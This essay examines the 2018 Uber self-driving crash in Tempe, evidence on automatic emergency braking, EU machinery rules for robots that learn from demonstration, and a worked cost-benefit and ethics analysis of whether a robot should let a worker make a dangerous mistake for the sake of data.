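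The car's braking limits probably did more harm than the delay. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped it just short of her, or at least made the impact much slower. These rough estimates ignore the time brakes take to respond.

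The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking systems, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had arranged for them to switch off whenever its software was controlling the car. Both companies said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which system to follow if both gave commands.

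Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and would have cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at the top of the speed range for Volvo's pedestrian braking, which ended at 43 mph. The British group Thatcham Research ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

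Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. It had moved its radar to another frequency and settled which system had priority, so Volvo's emergency braking stayed enabled. It had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, so that result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

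### An operator with almost nothing to do

The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, had supervised 73 trips on this route and had received a performance reward a few months earlier. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction.

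The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means that people monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. Studies in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial plants have found that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable.

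Suppose one trip in a thousand needs an emergency takeover. An operator who has made 73 trips then has a 93% chance of never having met such an emergency ($0.999^{73} \approx 0.93$), so in her experience looking away has probably always been safe.

Uber had weakened the other protections against this. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had discouraged the operator from watching television. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Uber therefore had evidence that its main safeguard was unreliable.

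The division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed the division's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests and the woman's decision to cross there, which it thought methamphetamine might have influenced.

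After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. If a chime had sounded after the operator had looked away for three seconds, she would have looked up about three seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that she had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact, so she would have had about one second to recognise the woman and react. A chime is worth having, but the car also needs brakes that work without the operator.

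The same weakness affects robots that learn from corrections, because the person watching will find it harder to stay alert as the robot improves.

### A lapse that nobody meant to learn from

The crash was not a dangerous trial in the sense used here. Uber was testing on public roads to learn about its software, and it asked operators to record the software's odd behaviour. But it did not withhold emergency braking to see what would happen to a pedestrian, or let operators look away to study their lapses. It tolerated those lapses because its plan assumed that operators would be attentive and provided too little backup for when they weren't. The crash is therefore weak evidence about whether a robot should ever let a person make a mistake for the sake of the data, but much stronger evidence that a system relying on a person as its safeguard also needs protection against that person's mistakes.

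After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software and reported that the car would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

Operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated such pedestrians. Uber was preparing its operators for an event that its software had no proper way to predict. A recording of any harmless crossing could have exposed the problem with changing labels before anyone died.

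Uber could also have measured false alarms more safely by having the software record when it would have braked, without braking. Because the car would have driven on, the log would show whether anything was there, which stays hidden when a filter blocks the action. Uber could have collected these records from thousands of trips while Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on as a backstop.

### What automatic braking prevents

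Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver has not.

The largest study of automatic emergency braking's effects is MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*. MITRE, a research organisation, combined police reports with carmakers' records of which cars had the equipment, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, according to MITRE (2025). Business Wire's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that the reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

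The study compares cars already on the road, so some of the difference may come from who drives them. But the difference is based on too many crashes to be due to chance, and its size would be hard to explain by drivers alone.

Pedestrian braking helped much less, reducing frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. This figure is the most relevant to the Tempe crash, and it is far below the 17 out of 20 in Volvo's simulation. Real sensors have to work in darkness and detect odd shapes and people who step out late. Volvo's brakes would have improved the woman's chances, but probably by less than the simulation suggests.

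### When the brakes act for nothing

The evidence on false activations is thinner. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a truckers' magazine, reports that some drivers blame them on guardrails in bends or the shadows of overpasses. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. In Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, a driver describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made her truck jackknife and nearly hit the median.

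Eighteen complaints can't be turned into a rate without the number of trucks or miles driven. Results from cars may not apply to trucks, because a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and its load can shift. For cars, the reduction in crashes suggests that braking does far more good than harm, but MITRE's headline figure counts crashes in which the equipped car hit the one ahead. It would miss a crash in which the equipped car braked for no reason and another vehicle hit it from behind.

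### The American rule in late 2026

Nearly all new American cars already have some form of automatic braking. Twenty carmakers had promised it voluntarily in 2016, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. A federal rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024 goes further by setting a standard of performance. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list its main requirements for new cars and light trucks:

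- They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph.
- They must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.
- They must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight.

The deadline for most carmakers was 1 September 2029. An industry group sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, and the court has kept the case on hold since February 2025. The group argues that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic and would make cars brake erratically.

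On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 1 September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as settled. The agency says that the technology has progressed less than it expected. In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, conditions close to those in Tempe. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal an "unnecessary delay".

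NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. By that estimate, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths in the long run, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems before the deadline. The agency has also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it would need to judge how strict the standard should be.

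## Factory robots taught by hand

A worker who teaches a robot arm by hand stands within its reach, so a lapse can injure her directly, whereas Uber's operator supervised the car from behind a windscreen. Factories used to avoid this danger by fencing robots off. Eder and colleagues point out that fences also made safety easier to prove, because engineers only had to show that the fence kept people out, not that the robot itself was safe.

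### Why each new task needs its own assessment

When Eder and colleagues wrote in 2014, the standards body ISO was drafting TS 15066, guidance for robots that share a workspace with people. The guidance replaced the fence with a risk assessment of one specific task. Experts list the task's hazards and then choose protective measures, such as a maximum speed, a minimum distance from the person, or a lighter tool with no sharp edges. To do this, they need the final versions of the robot, its software, the workplace and the task, and they have to foresee every dangerous condition.

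A robot taught on the spot learns its task from the worker, after the experts have left. Eder and colleagues conclude that both the teaching and each newly taught task need a safety assessment.

The robot's own motion needs to be assessed as well as the demonstration, because the two can differ. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a person how to swing up a pendulum. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because it had a different shape and grip. In a factory, a worker might carry a part past the edge of a guard with 10 cm to spare. If the robot's gripper sticks out 12 cm further than her hand did, the same route ends in a collision.

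### What became of three proposals

Eder and colleagues proposed building safety requirements into the learning algorithm so that the robot would learn only safe ways of doing the task. Research has partly achieved this. The filter that Ma and colleagues built into their robot models works, but only if someone supplies the limits. The learners that Papadopoulos and Vouros tested had no information about the limits, and all of them broke some.

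Another proposal was to check the robot while it works. Eder and colleagues took this from the computer scientist John Rushby, who called it "just-in-time certification". Engineers write the safety requirements in a form that software can check, and a monitor then blocks any action that would violate them. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, whereas an assessor working in advance has to consider everything it might learn to do.

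This proposal has worked best. Safety filters and the failure predictors in *SafeMimic* are both monitors of this kind, and the predictors prevented nearly all of a household robot's unsafe actions. But experts still have to identify the hazards beforehand.

Eder and colleagues also asked whether teaching could move entirely into virtual reality. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues came close with their virtual room, but their robot did worse in reality than in simulation. That drop is tolerable when a robot is handling a box on a shelf, but such a robot would be hard to trust near a person's hand. Virtual teaching has not replaced hand-guiding in assembly work. Virtual reality can more easily be used to measure how a tired or distracted person behaves beside a robot, without exposing anyone to danger.

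### Injuries around robots

US figures on robot injuries are incomplete because no surveillance system tracks them specifically. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the national census of fatal work injuries by keyword and found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The search would miss any report that described the machine in other words, and the total does not show how many of the dead were teaching or programming a robot.

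A 1987 study found that line workers were at the greatest risk, followed by maintenance workers and then programmers. It attributed most injuries to poor workplace design and human error. In one breakdown of robot injuries, 56% were from pinching, which is the hazard at the press, and 44% were from impact.

A ranking by number of injuries can mislead, because people who program robots spend far less time near them than line workers do. Suppose a factory records ten injuries to line workers in 100,000 hours beside its robots, and three to programmers in 5,000 hours. The programmers have fewer injuries, but their injury rate per hour is six times as high. Without the hours, nobody can tell whether teaching is a dangerous job. The actual injury figures are also too old to cover much use of robots that learn from demonstration.

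Better data may come from Europe. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, requires member states to report accidents and serious "close calls" to the European Commission every five years, starting in July 2025. Close calls are valuable because they show what went wrong without an injury. But the requirement mainly covers a list of higher-risk machines. The list includes manually loaded metal presses and machines whose safety functions use machine learning, but not ordinary robot arms.

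### Speed, switches and distance

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, includes most of the guidance that Eder and colleagues saw in draft. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but manufacturers generally follow this one.

While somebody is teaching a robot in manual mode, the usual speed limit is 250 mm per second, the figure in OSHA's old directive. The robot also moves only while the person holds a three-position enabling switch in its middle position. A frightened person may let go or clench their hand, and either action stops the robot.

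The switch helps less against a slip, because a worker who has not noticed the danger keeps holding it. Even at the reduced speed, the arm can close a small gap before she reacts, in which case the switch only shortens the crush.

When the robot works by itself, sensors can keep it away from people. The distance it needs follows from how far both will move before it stops:

$$S = v_p\left(t + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

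Here $v_p$ is the person's walking speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t$ is the system's reaction time, and $a$ is the robot's braking deceleration. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the robot is moving at 250 mm per second, it has to start braking when the person is 0.36 m away. At 1 m/s, the distance is 1.1 m. Real systems add a margin for sensor errors and for an outstretched arm.

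The formula is useless for hand-guiding because the person is already touching the robot, so protection has to come from limits on speed and force. Raising the speed from 250 mm/s to 1 m/s multiplies the energy of an impact by 16, so a low speed makes blows much less dangerous. It helps less against trapping, because even a slow arm can keep squeezing, and the system has to detect the contact and stop pushing. Eder and colleagues add that contact force varies so much between people that a robot might need a calibration phase with each operator.

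The Machinery Regulation adds binding requirements for work with a guard open or a protective device switched off. The machine's mode selector must do four things at once:

- disable all other operating modes
- allow dangerous movements only while somebody keeps a control pressed
- allow them only at reduced risk, and prevent one step from triggering another, such as a press closing because a blank has arrived
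- stop anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by acting on the machine's sensors, whether or not they mean to

The last requirement is a poor fit for hand-guiding. Many hand-guided arms move because sensors in the joints detect the worker's push, so a literal reading would forbid teaching them this way with a guard open if the movement is dangerous. When a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the regulation allows other measures that make the area safe. A manufacturer would probably rely on those measures, or argue that the arm is too slow and weak for the movement to count as dangerous.

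### European rules for machines that keep learning

The regulation largely settles whether a robot should allow a mistake or stop it, at least for machines on sale. Control systems must be built so that "reasonably foreseeable human errors" during operation do not lead to hazardous situations. A robot that predicted an injury but didn't stop because it was collecting data would clearly break this rule. Manufacturers must also remove hazards where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn people about the remaining hazards. A warning alone is therefore not enough if the machine could have stopped.

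The emergency stop must back up other protection, not replace it. Designers must also avoid giving operators monitoring work that "requires lengthy concentration". Uber's test cars, which were not subject to this law, would have done badly on both requirements.

For machines whose behaviour evolves, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the learning. The machine must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, and the regulation explicitly applies this rule to the learning phase.

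A robot may therefore learn how to load the press, but not that the gap is safe. For example, if a robot's map of forbidden squares controlled a safety function, the robot could not lawfully mark the square under the crane as safe after seeing a worker walk through it. It could still learn extra limits, as long as they created no new danger. But an overcautious filter could not relax its own limits if that might put somebody at risk, so the false alarms would continue until the manufacturer had assessed a new version. At a press, those false alarms seem acceptable.

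Safety functions that keep learning, such as a camera system that detects hands and continues training after sale, face stricter checks. Manufacturers cannot certify these functions themselves and must have an outside body do it. A robot that learns its task but has a fixed, conventional stop function is not in this category.

The law does not cover machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so it would not prevent a university from running a dangerous trial. Laws on workplace safety and research with people still apply.

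### What applies in December 2026

None of these safety requirements is binding yet. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, and machines lawfully put on the market before then can stay on sale. A correction moved the date from 14 January, but some announcements still give the original date, including *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

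Industry groups asked for more time. A joint paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warned that companies and authorities might interpret the new requirements differently. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements, including the software log described below, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. The official text of May 2026 kept the January date for these provisions, and the July amendments did not change it.

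Those amendments came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), there were no standards for AI under the regulation in August 2026. Until such standards exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

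*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a European Trade Union Confederation article in Social Europe, objects that moving machinery out of the AI Act leaves a two-year gap without binding AI safeguards in machinery. The gap exists, but it would have existed without the move, because the same law postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028. The article also claims that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations comparable to the AI Act's. That is wrong if such obligations include limits on what a machine may do after learning, which the regulation does set. The article is right that the regulation has little on the quality of training data, which matters a great deal for a robot that copies people. Nobody knows yet how much of the AI Act's training data requirements the Commission will carry over.

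In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A company that ignored published work on safety filters might find that hard to defend after an accident.

### A fast reach past a guard

Suppose a factory buys a robot arm in February 2027, after the new requirements have started to apply. The arm keeps learning from demonstrations after sale. A worker teaches it to move parts from a conveyor to a machine, with a guard between the arm and a walkway. The proper route goes behind the guard and takes six seconds. To save two seconds, she pulls the arm round the end of the guard and across the corner of the walkway at about 1 m/s.

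The controller should hold the arm to its reduced speed, so the operator feels it drag. When the arm reaches the edge of its defined movement space, the controller should stop it and not extend the space in response to her push. If she lets go of the switch, the arm should stop wherever it is.

The regulation does not forbid the factory from recording the demonstration. The robot could use the part done behind the guard as an example to copy and the attempted shortcut as a rejected plan, as Jiang and colleagues did with plans their operators overrode. The robot must be able to record data about its software's safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety-software versions runs for five years.

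Both records exist "exclusively" to show the authorities that the machine complies. That could seriously hinder learning, because designers need a log of blocked actions to find out how often their filter is wrong. "Exclusively" may limit only the purpose of the compulsory record, in which case a company could keep a second copy for training. A cautious company would record training data separately and tell the workers about it, since video of an identifiable person is personal data.

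Now suppose that the shortcut got into the robot's training after all, and months later the robot swings across the walkway at 1 m/s and hits somebody. Slowing the original demonstration would not have prevented this if the software speeds up learned movements. Responsibility would depend on why the reach was possible:

| Cause | Who probably answers under the machinery rules |
|---|---|
| The controller let the arm leave its defined movement space | The robot's manufacturer |
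| The factory assembled the robot and guard itself and included the walkway in the space | The factory, as manufacturer of the whole installation |
| The factory altered the machine in an unplanned way that created a danger and required new guards and changes to the safety controls | The factory, as manufacturer of the altered machine |

The last row describes a substantial modification under the regulation. Politis reports that anyone who makes one counts as the manufacturer and has to repeat the whole certification. Teaching a new task would not normally qualify, because a manufacturer that sells a teachable robot has planned for teaching. The worker is not in the table because these rules put duties on companies that make, import or sell machines. Manufacturers have to design for predictable behaviour like her shortcut. Her employer may still have duties under national workplace law.

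In 2024 the EU adopted a new product liability directive, which lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which would include this robot.

The manufacturer could argue that the robot was sound when it left the factory and that the customer's worker taught it the fault. The directive limits that defence where the cause was software within the manufacturer's control. Courts will have to decide whether behaviour that a customer taught the robot is within the manufacturer's control. The injured person's stronger argument would be that a robot that can learn to swing across a walkway was defective from the start.

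### Broken parts and sore shoulders

The machinery rules protect objects much less than people. They cover property only "where appropriate", and they define a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health. A robot that drops parts while it learns therefore breaks no safety requirement unless a part could hit somebody. This lets robots make the harmless mistakes they learn from most easily. But a factory and its supplier have to agree by contract who pays for a smashed workpiece, because the new liability directive excludes property used only for work.

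Injuries that develop slowly are harder to guard against. Manufacturers must reduce fatigue and physical stress to the minimum possible, allow for differences in people's strength and size, and avoid physically demanding postures and a pace set by the machine, but the regulation gives no figures. A shoulder strain also builds up gradually, so there is no single moment for a monitor to detect.

A learning robot could cause such an injury without making any dangerous movement. Suppose a tall worker teaches it to hand over parts, and it copies her handover height. A shorter colleague on the next shift then has to reach above her shoulder for every part. At two parts a minute for seven hours, she does so 840 times a shift. Every reach passes the safety filter, and behaviour cloning does not teach the robot to lower its hand. The robot could count how often each person reaches above the shoulder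 and warn a supervisor, but the regulation does not specify how many reaches would require a warning.

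## A worked example: a hand near a press

The Machinery Regulation forbids a dangerous trial on a machine for sale but not on one built for laboratory research. Rules can also forbid things that would do more good than harm, so we still need to judge the argument for such a trial on its merits. The case below and its numbers are hypothetical.

A worker teaching a robot arm to load a press reaches past the press for a blank. The robot can block her. Its software has two estimates of how often such a reach injures someone, 2 times in 100 and 2 times in 1,000, and gives each a probability of 50%. The designers want to know which estimate is right and could find out by letting her reach and recording what happens.

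### What one reach teaches

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each estimate according to how well it fits the outcome. The probability of the higher risk after a harmless reach, and after an injury, is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.998} \approx 0.495, \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.002} \approx 0.91$$

A harmless reach lowers the probability that the higher risk estimate is correct from 50% to 49.5%, because nearly all reaches are harmless under either estimate. An injury raises it to 91%. The two estimates average 1.1%, so the robot would learn much only from the roughly 1 trial in 100 that injured the worker.

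The probability that the higher risk is correct would fall below 5% only after 162 harmless reaches in a row. If the higher risk is correct, 162 reaches would cause about three injuries on average, and the chance of no injuries is about 4%.

This assumes that one of the two estimates is exactly right. Without that assumption, the designers could use the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If nothing has gone wrong in $n$ attempts, and $n$ is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about $3/n$. The 3 comes from the chance of $n$ harmless attempts in a row:

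$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad pn \approx 3$$

The designers would need about 3,000 reaches without an injury to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. They would expect about 60 injuries in that many reaches at the higher risk and about six at the lower, so they would have to stop long before reaching 3,000.

The rule also shows that a worker's own experience is weak evidence of safety. If she has reached past the press 100 times unhurt, she can rule out only risks above about 3%, so either estimate could still be right.

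However, the rule works badly as an input to a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in further calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose workers have made one kind of reach 100 times and another 1,000 times, with no injuries from either. The rule gives limits of 3% and 0.3%, so the first reach looks ten times as dangerous only because there is less data on it. The average risk of 1.1% is the better figure for the decision about the press.

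### Whether the answer would change anything

Information has value only if it could change what somebody does. The designers should therefore allow the trial only if what it teaches, beyond what the best safe substitute would teach, is worth more than the expected harm:

$$V_{\text{trial}} - V_{\text{substitute}} > p\,H$$

Here $p$ is the chance of harm and $H$ is its cost. Suppose a block wastes ten seconds of the worker's time, or about 10 cents, and she will make 10,000 more such reaches. The robot should block a reach whenever the expected loss from allowing it is more than 10 cents. The table applies the same two risks to three kinds of harm:

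| | Dropped part | Scratched tool | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost | $20 | $300 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per reach at the higher risk | $0.40 | $6 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss per reach at the lower risk | $0.04 | $0.60 | $1,000 |
| Cheaper response at the higher risk | Block | Block | Block |
| Cheaper response at the lower risk | Allow | Block | Block |
| Most that knowing the risk could save over 10,000 reaches | $300 | $0 | $0 |
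| Expected loss in 500 trial reaches | $110 | $1,650 | $2.75 million |

For the dropped part, a robot that doesn't know the risk should block every reach, at 10 cents each. If it knew the risk was the lower one, it could allow every reach at an expected cost of 4 cents each. The chance of this is one half, so the expected saving from knowing the risk is 3 cents per reach, or $300 over 10,000 reaches. A trial of 500 reaches would nearly settle which risk is the true one, since the worker would drop about ten parts at the higher risk and one at the lower. The trial is worth its cost, but if the factory can use scrap parts that cost nothing to drop, it should run the trial with those instead.

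In the scratched-tool case, the robot should block the reach at either risk, so learning which risk applies would not change its decision. If each block held up the line for two minutes, at a cost of $1.20, the robot should allow the reach at the lower risk and block it at the higher one, so the designers would want to know which applies. But they could cover the tool in masking tape and count the marks. They would learn as much from the marks as from scratches, so they would still have no reason to risk the tool.

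The robot should also block at either risk when the possible harm is an injury. Putting a price on a hand is crude, but the conclusion holds for any injury that costs more than $50. The difference between the two risks would matter only if a block cost between $1,000 and $10,000, as it might if the worker were reaching in to free a trapped colleague rather than teaching a robot. Allowing the reach to save ten seconds would make sense only if the risk were below 1 in 5 million. By the rule of three, it would take 15 million harmless reaches to show that.

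Two injuries in every thousand reaches is already a good enough reason to fix the other presses, so the manufacturer doesn't need a recording of an injury to decide. This answers the argument that the trial is justified because its lesson protects other people too. On that argument, a trial with a 1.1% chance of injury would break even if it prevented 0.011 injuries elsewhere, and if the recording of one injury led the manufacturer to fix a thousand presses, the trial could prevent many more injuries than it caused.

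### Safer ways to learn the same thing

The worker is injured if the gap closes while her hand is still in it and the force is enough to hurt her. A test with a dummy hand can measure only the force.

If the arm moves at a tenth of its normal speed and a soft block replaces the metal one, the worker can reach naturally while the cameras record where her hand goes. However, the slow arm also gives her more time to react, so the results will make the reach look safer than it is at full speed.

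Recording near-miss distances gives the most information per reach, because even a harmless reach produces a measurement instead of just a "no". Suppose the smallest gap between hand and machine on each reach follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and an injury happens when the gap falls to zero. A risk of 2% then means an average gap of 6.2 cm, and a risk of 0.2% means 8.6 cm. Telling these two risks apart with 95% confidence takes about nine measured reaches on average, compared with 162 if the log records only injuries. The press can be off during these reaches, so nobody needs to be in danger. The robot arm was likewise stationary when Yang and colleagues recorded people's near misses.

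This calculation depends on the shape of the curve, especially at its rare extremes, and nine reaches are too few to check it. It also assumes that injuries have the same causes as near misses and differ only by luck. Researchers have tested this assumption in road traffic.

### Filming drivers' mistakes without stopping them

Naturalistic driving studies are the closest precedent for letting people make mistakes in order to learn from them. Researchers install cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and let them drive as usual. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) recorded 241 people over about 2 million miles, mostly around Washington, DC. The drivers had 82 crashes, only 15 of which were reported to the police, as well as 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. To record more crashes, the researchers had recruited more young and high-mileage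 drivers than a representative sample would include.

In almost 80% of the recorded crashes, the driver had looked away from the road just before the trouble began. Earlier estimates put the share caused by distraction at about 25%. Drowsiness contributed to 12% of the recorded crashes, compared with 2% to 4% in most crash databases. Police reports miss much of this because drivers forget what happened or hide it.

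A larger American study, SHRP 2, followed. According to *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*, it covered more than 5.5 million trips, and *Crashing Left vs. Right* counts 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes among its 3,545 participants. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that driving well above the speed limit multiplied the risk by about 13. Following too closely, which researchers had thought dangerous, rarely appeared in the crashes they analysed. Machines can also learn from these recordings, which researchers collected without staging accidents or holding back safety devices. *A Machine Learning Framework for Automated Accident Detection Based on Multimodal Sensors* uses 546 of the recorded accidents to develop software that recognises a crash.

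The studies also show the limits of near misses as evidence about crashes. In the 100-car study's conflicts with a car ahead, all 14 crashes involved a stopped car, while most of the near-crashes and lesser incidents involved a moving one. Researchers would have learned little about the crashes from measured distances to moving cars. Likewise, near misses by a press worker who is watching the gap may be a poor guide to what happens when she looks away. The number of near misses per crash also varies, from about nine in the 100-car study to fewer than two in SHRP 2, at least partly because SHRP 2 counted a tyre leaving the road as a crash.

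Even researchers who wanted to see bad driving did not let all of it continue. In its *Participant Consent Form*, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute asked SHRP 2 volunteers to "drive as you normally would" for a year in return for $500. It told them to expect no direct benefit and let anyone leave at any time. It also reserved the right to remove people who habitually drove drunk or ran red lights at high speed, and to report them to the authorities. Dingus and colleagues had earlier replaced some drivers who repeatedly crashed their leased cars.

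The driving studies did not remove any protection either. The consent form includes a promise that the equipment will not change the car's safety characteristics. Technicians collected most of the recordings only every three to six months, too late to prevent anything, but the robot at the press can stop the injury in time. The studies are therefore a good reason to record every mistake that gets past the robot's protection, but not to switch that protection off.

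### The argument for allowing the reach

Somebody who still wants the robot to let the worker reach in has to defend five claims:

1. No safer method would teach the same lesson.
2. The robot can recognise that the reach is a mistake.
3. Any harm would be limited and reversible.
4. The person at risk has agreed.
5. The robot will store the lesson as something to avoid.

Dummy hands, slow motion and distance measurements all count against the claim that no safer method would do. Defenders of the claim can rightly reply that people in a staged test know they are safe, so these methods don't show what a worker does when danger surprises her. Naturalistic recording does show this. It is slow when injuries are rare, but the factory can wait, since it loses only ten seconds per block.

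Recognising a mistake is hard for the robot because a slip, a wrong belief and a sound technique can look the same. Dingus and colleagues had a similar problem. In many near-crashes the car moved almost exactly as it did in ordinary driving, so a person had to check the video. Labelling mistakes afterwards, as their study did, works for learning from mistakes that happen anyway. But a robot that deliberately lets a mistake run has to recognise it beforehand, and the better it does so, the less it has left to learn. If the robot were already 99% sure of the higher risk, an injury would only raise that to 99.9%.

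A press can take off a finger, so the claim that the harm is limited and reversible fails there. It might hold for a weaker machine, and medical research offers a rough scale for judging it. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 such trials with more than 15,000 participants. The review found 24 serious adverse events, which is under 0.2% of participants, and no deaths or permanent damage. The paper also describes David Resnik's proposal that no study should expose anyone to more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability.

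One reach at the lower risk, 0.2%, is within Resnik's 1% limit, and one at the higher risk is twice the limit. But a volunteer usually takes part once, whereas the worker reaches past the press all day. Even at the lower risk, her cumulative risk exceeds 1% after six reaches. Engineers could pad the gap or limit the force until the worst outcome is a bruise, which would answer the objection, but then the reach would no longer be a dangerous trial.

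Consent is the most disputed of the five. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* reports no consensus on whether research with healthy volunteers needs an upper limit on risk. Some ethicists think a competent adult's informed consent is enough if the research is valuable. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, argue that consent has limits. For example, a person's agreement to Russian roulette does not make it acceptable for others to play it with them. People benefit from being able to consent because it lets them cooperate on terms they choose. But they also make mistakes, and a power to consent to anything would make some of those mistakes disastrous while rarely doing any good. Segal and Wendler conclude that people are better off without so broad a power, and therefore do not have it.

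They set no exact limit, but a worker would gain very little from being able to let a robot crush her hand for data. She reaches in because she has not noticed the danger, so if the robot asks for her consent first, she will pull back, and if it doesn't, she has not agreed to this risk.

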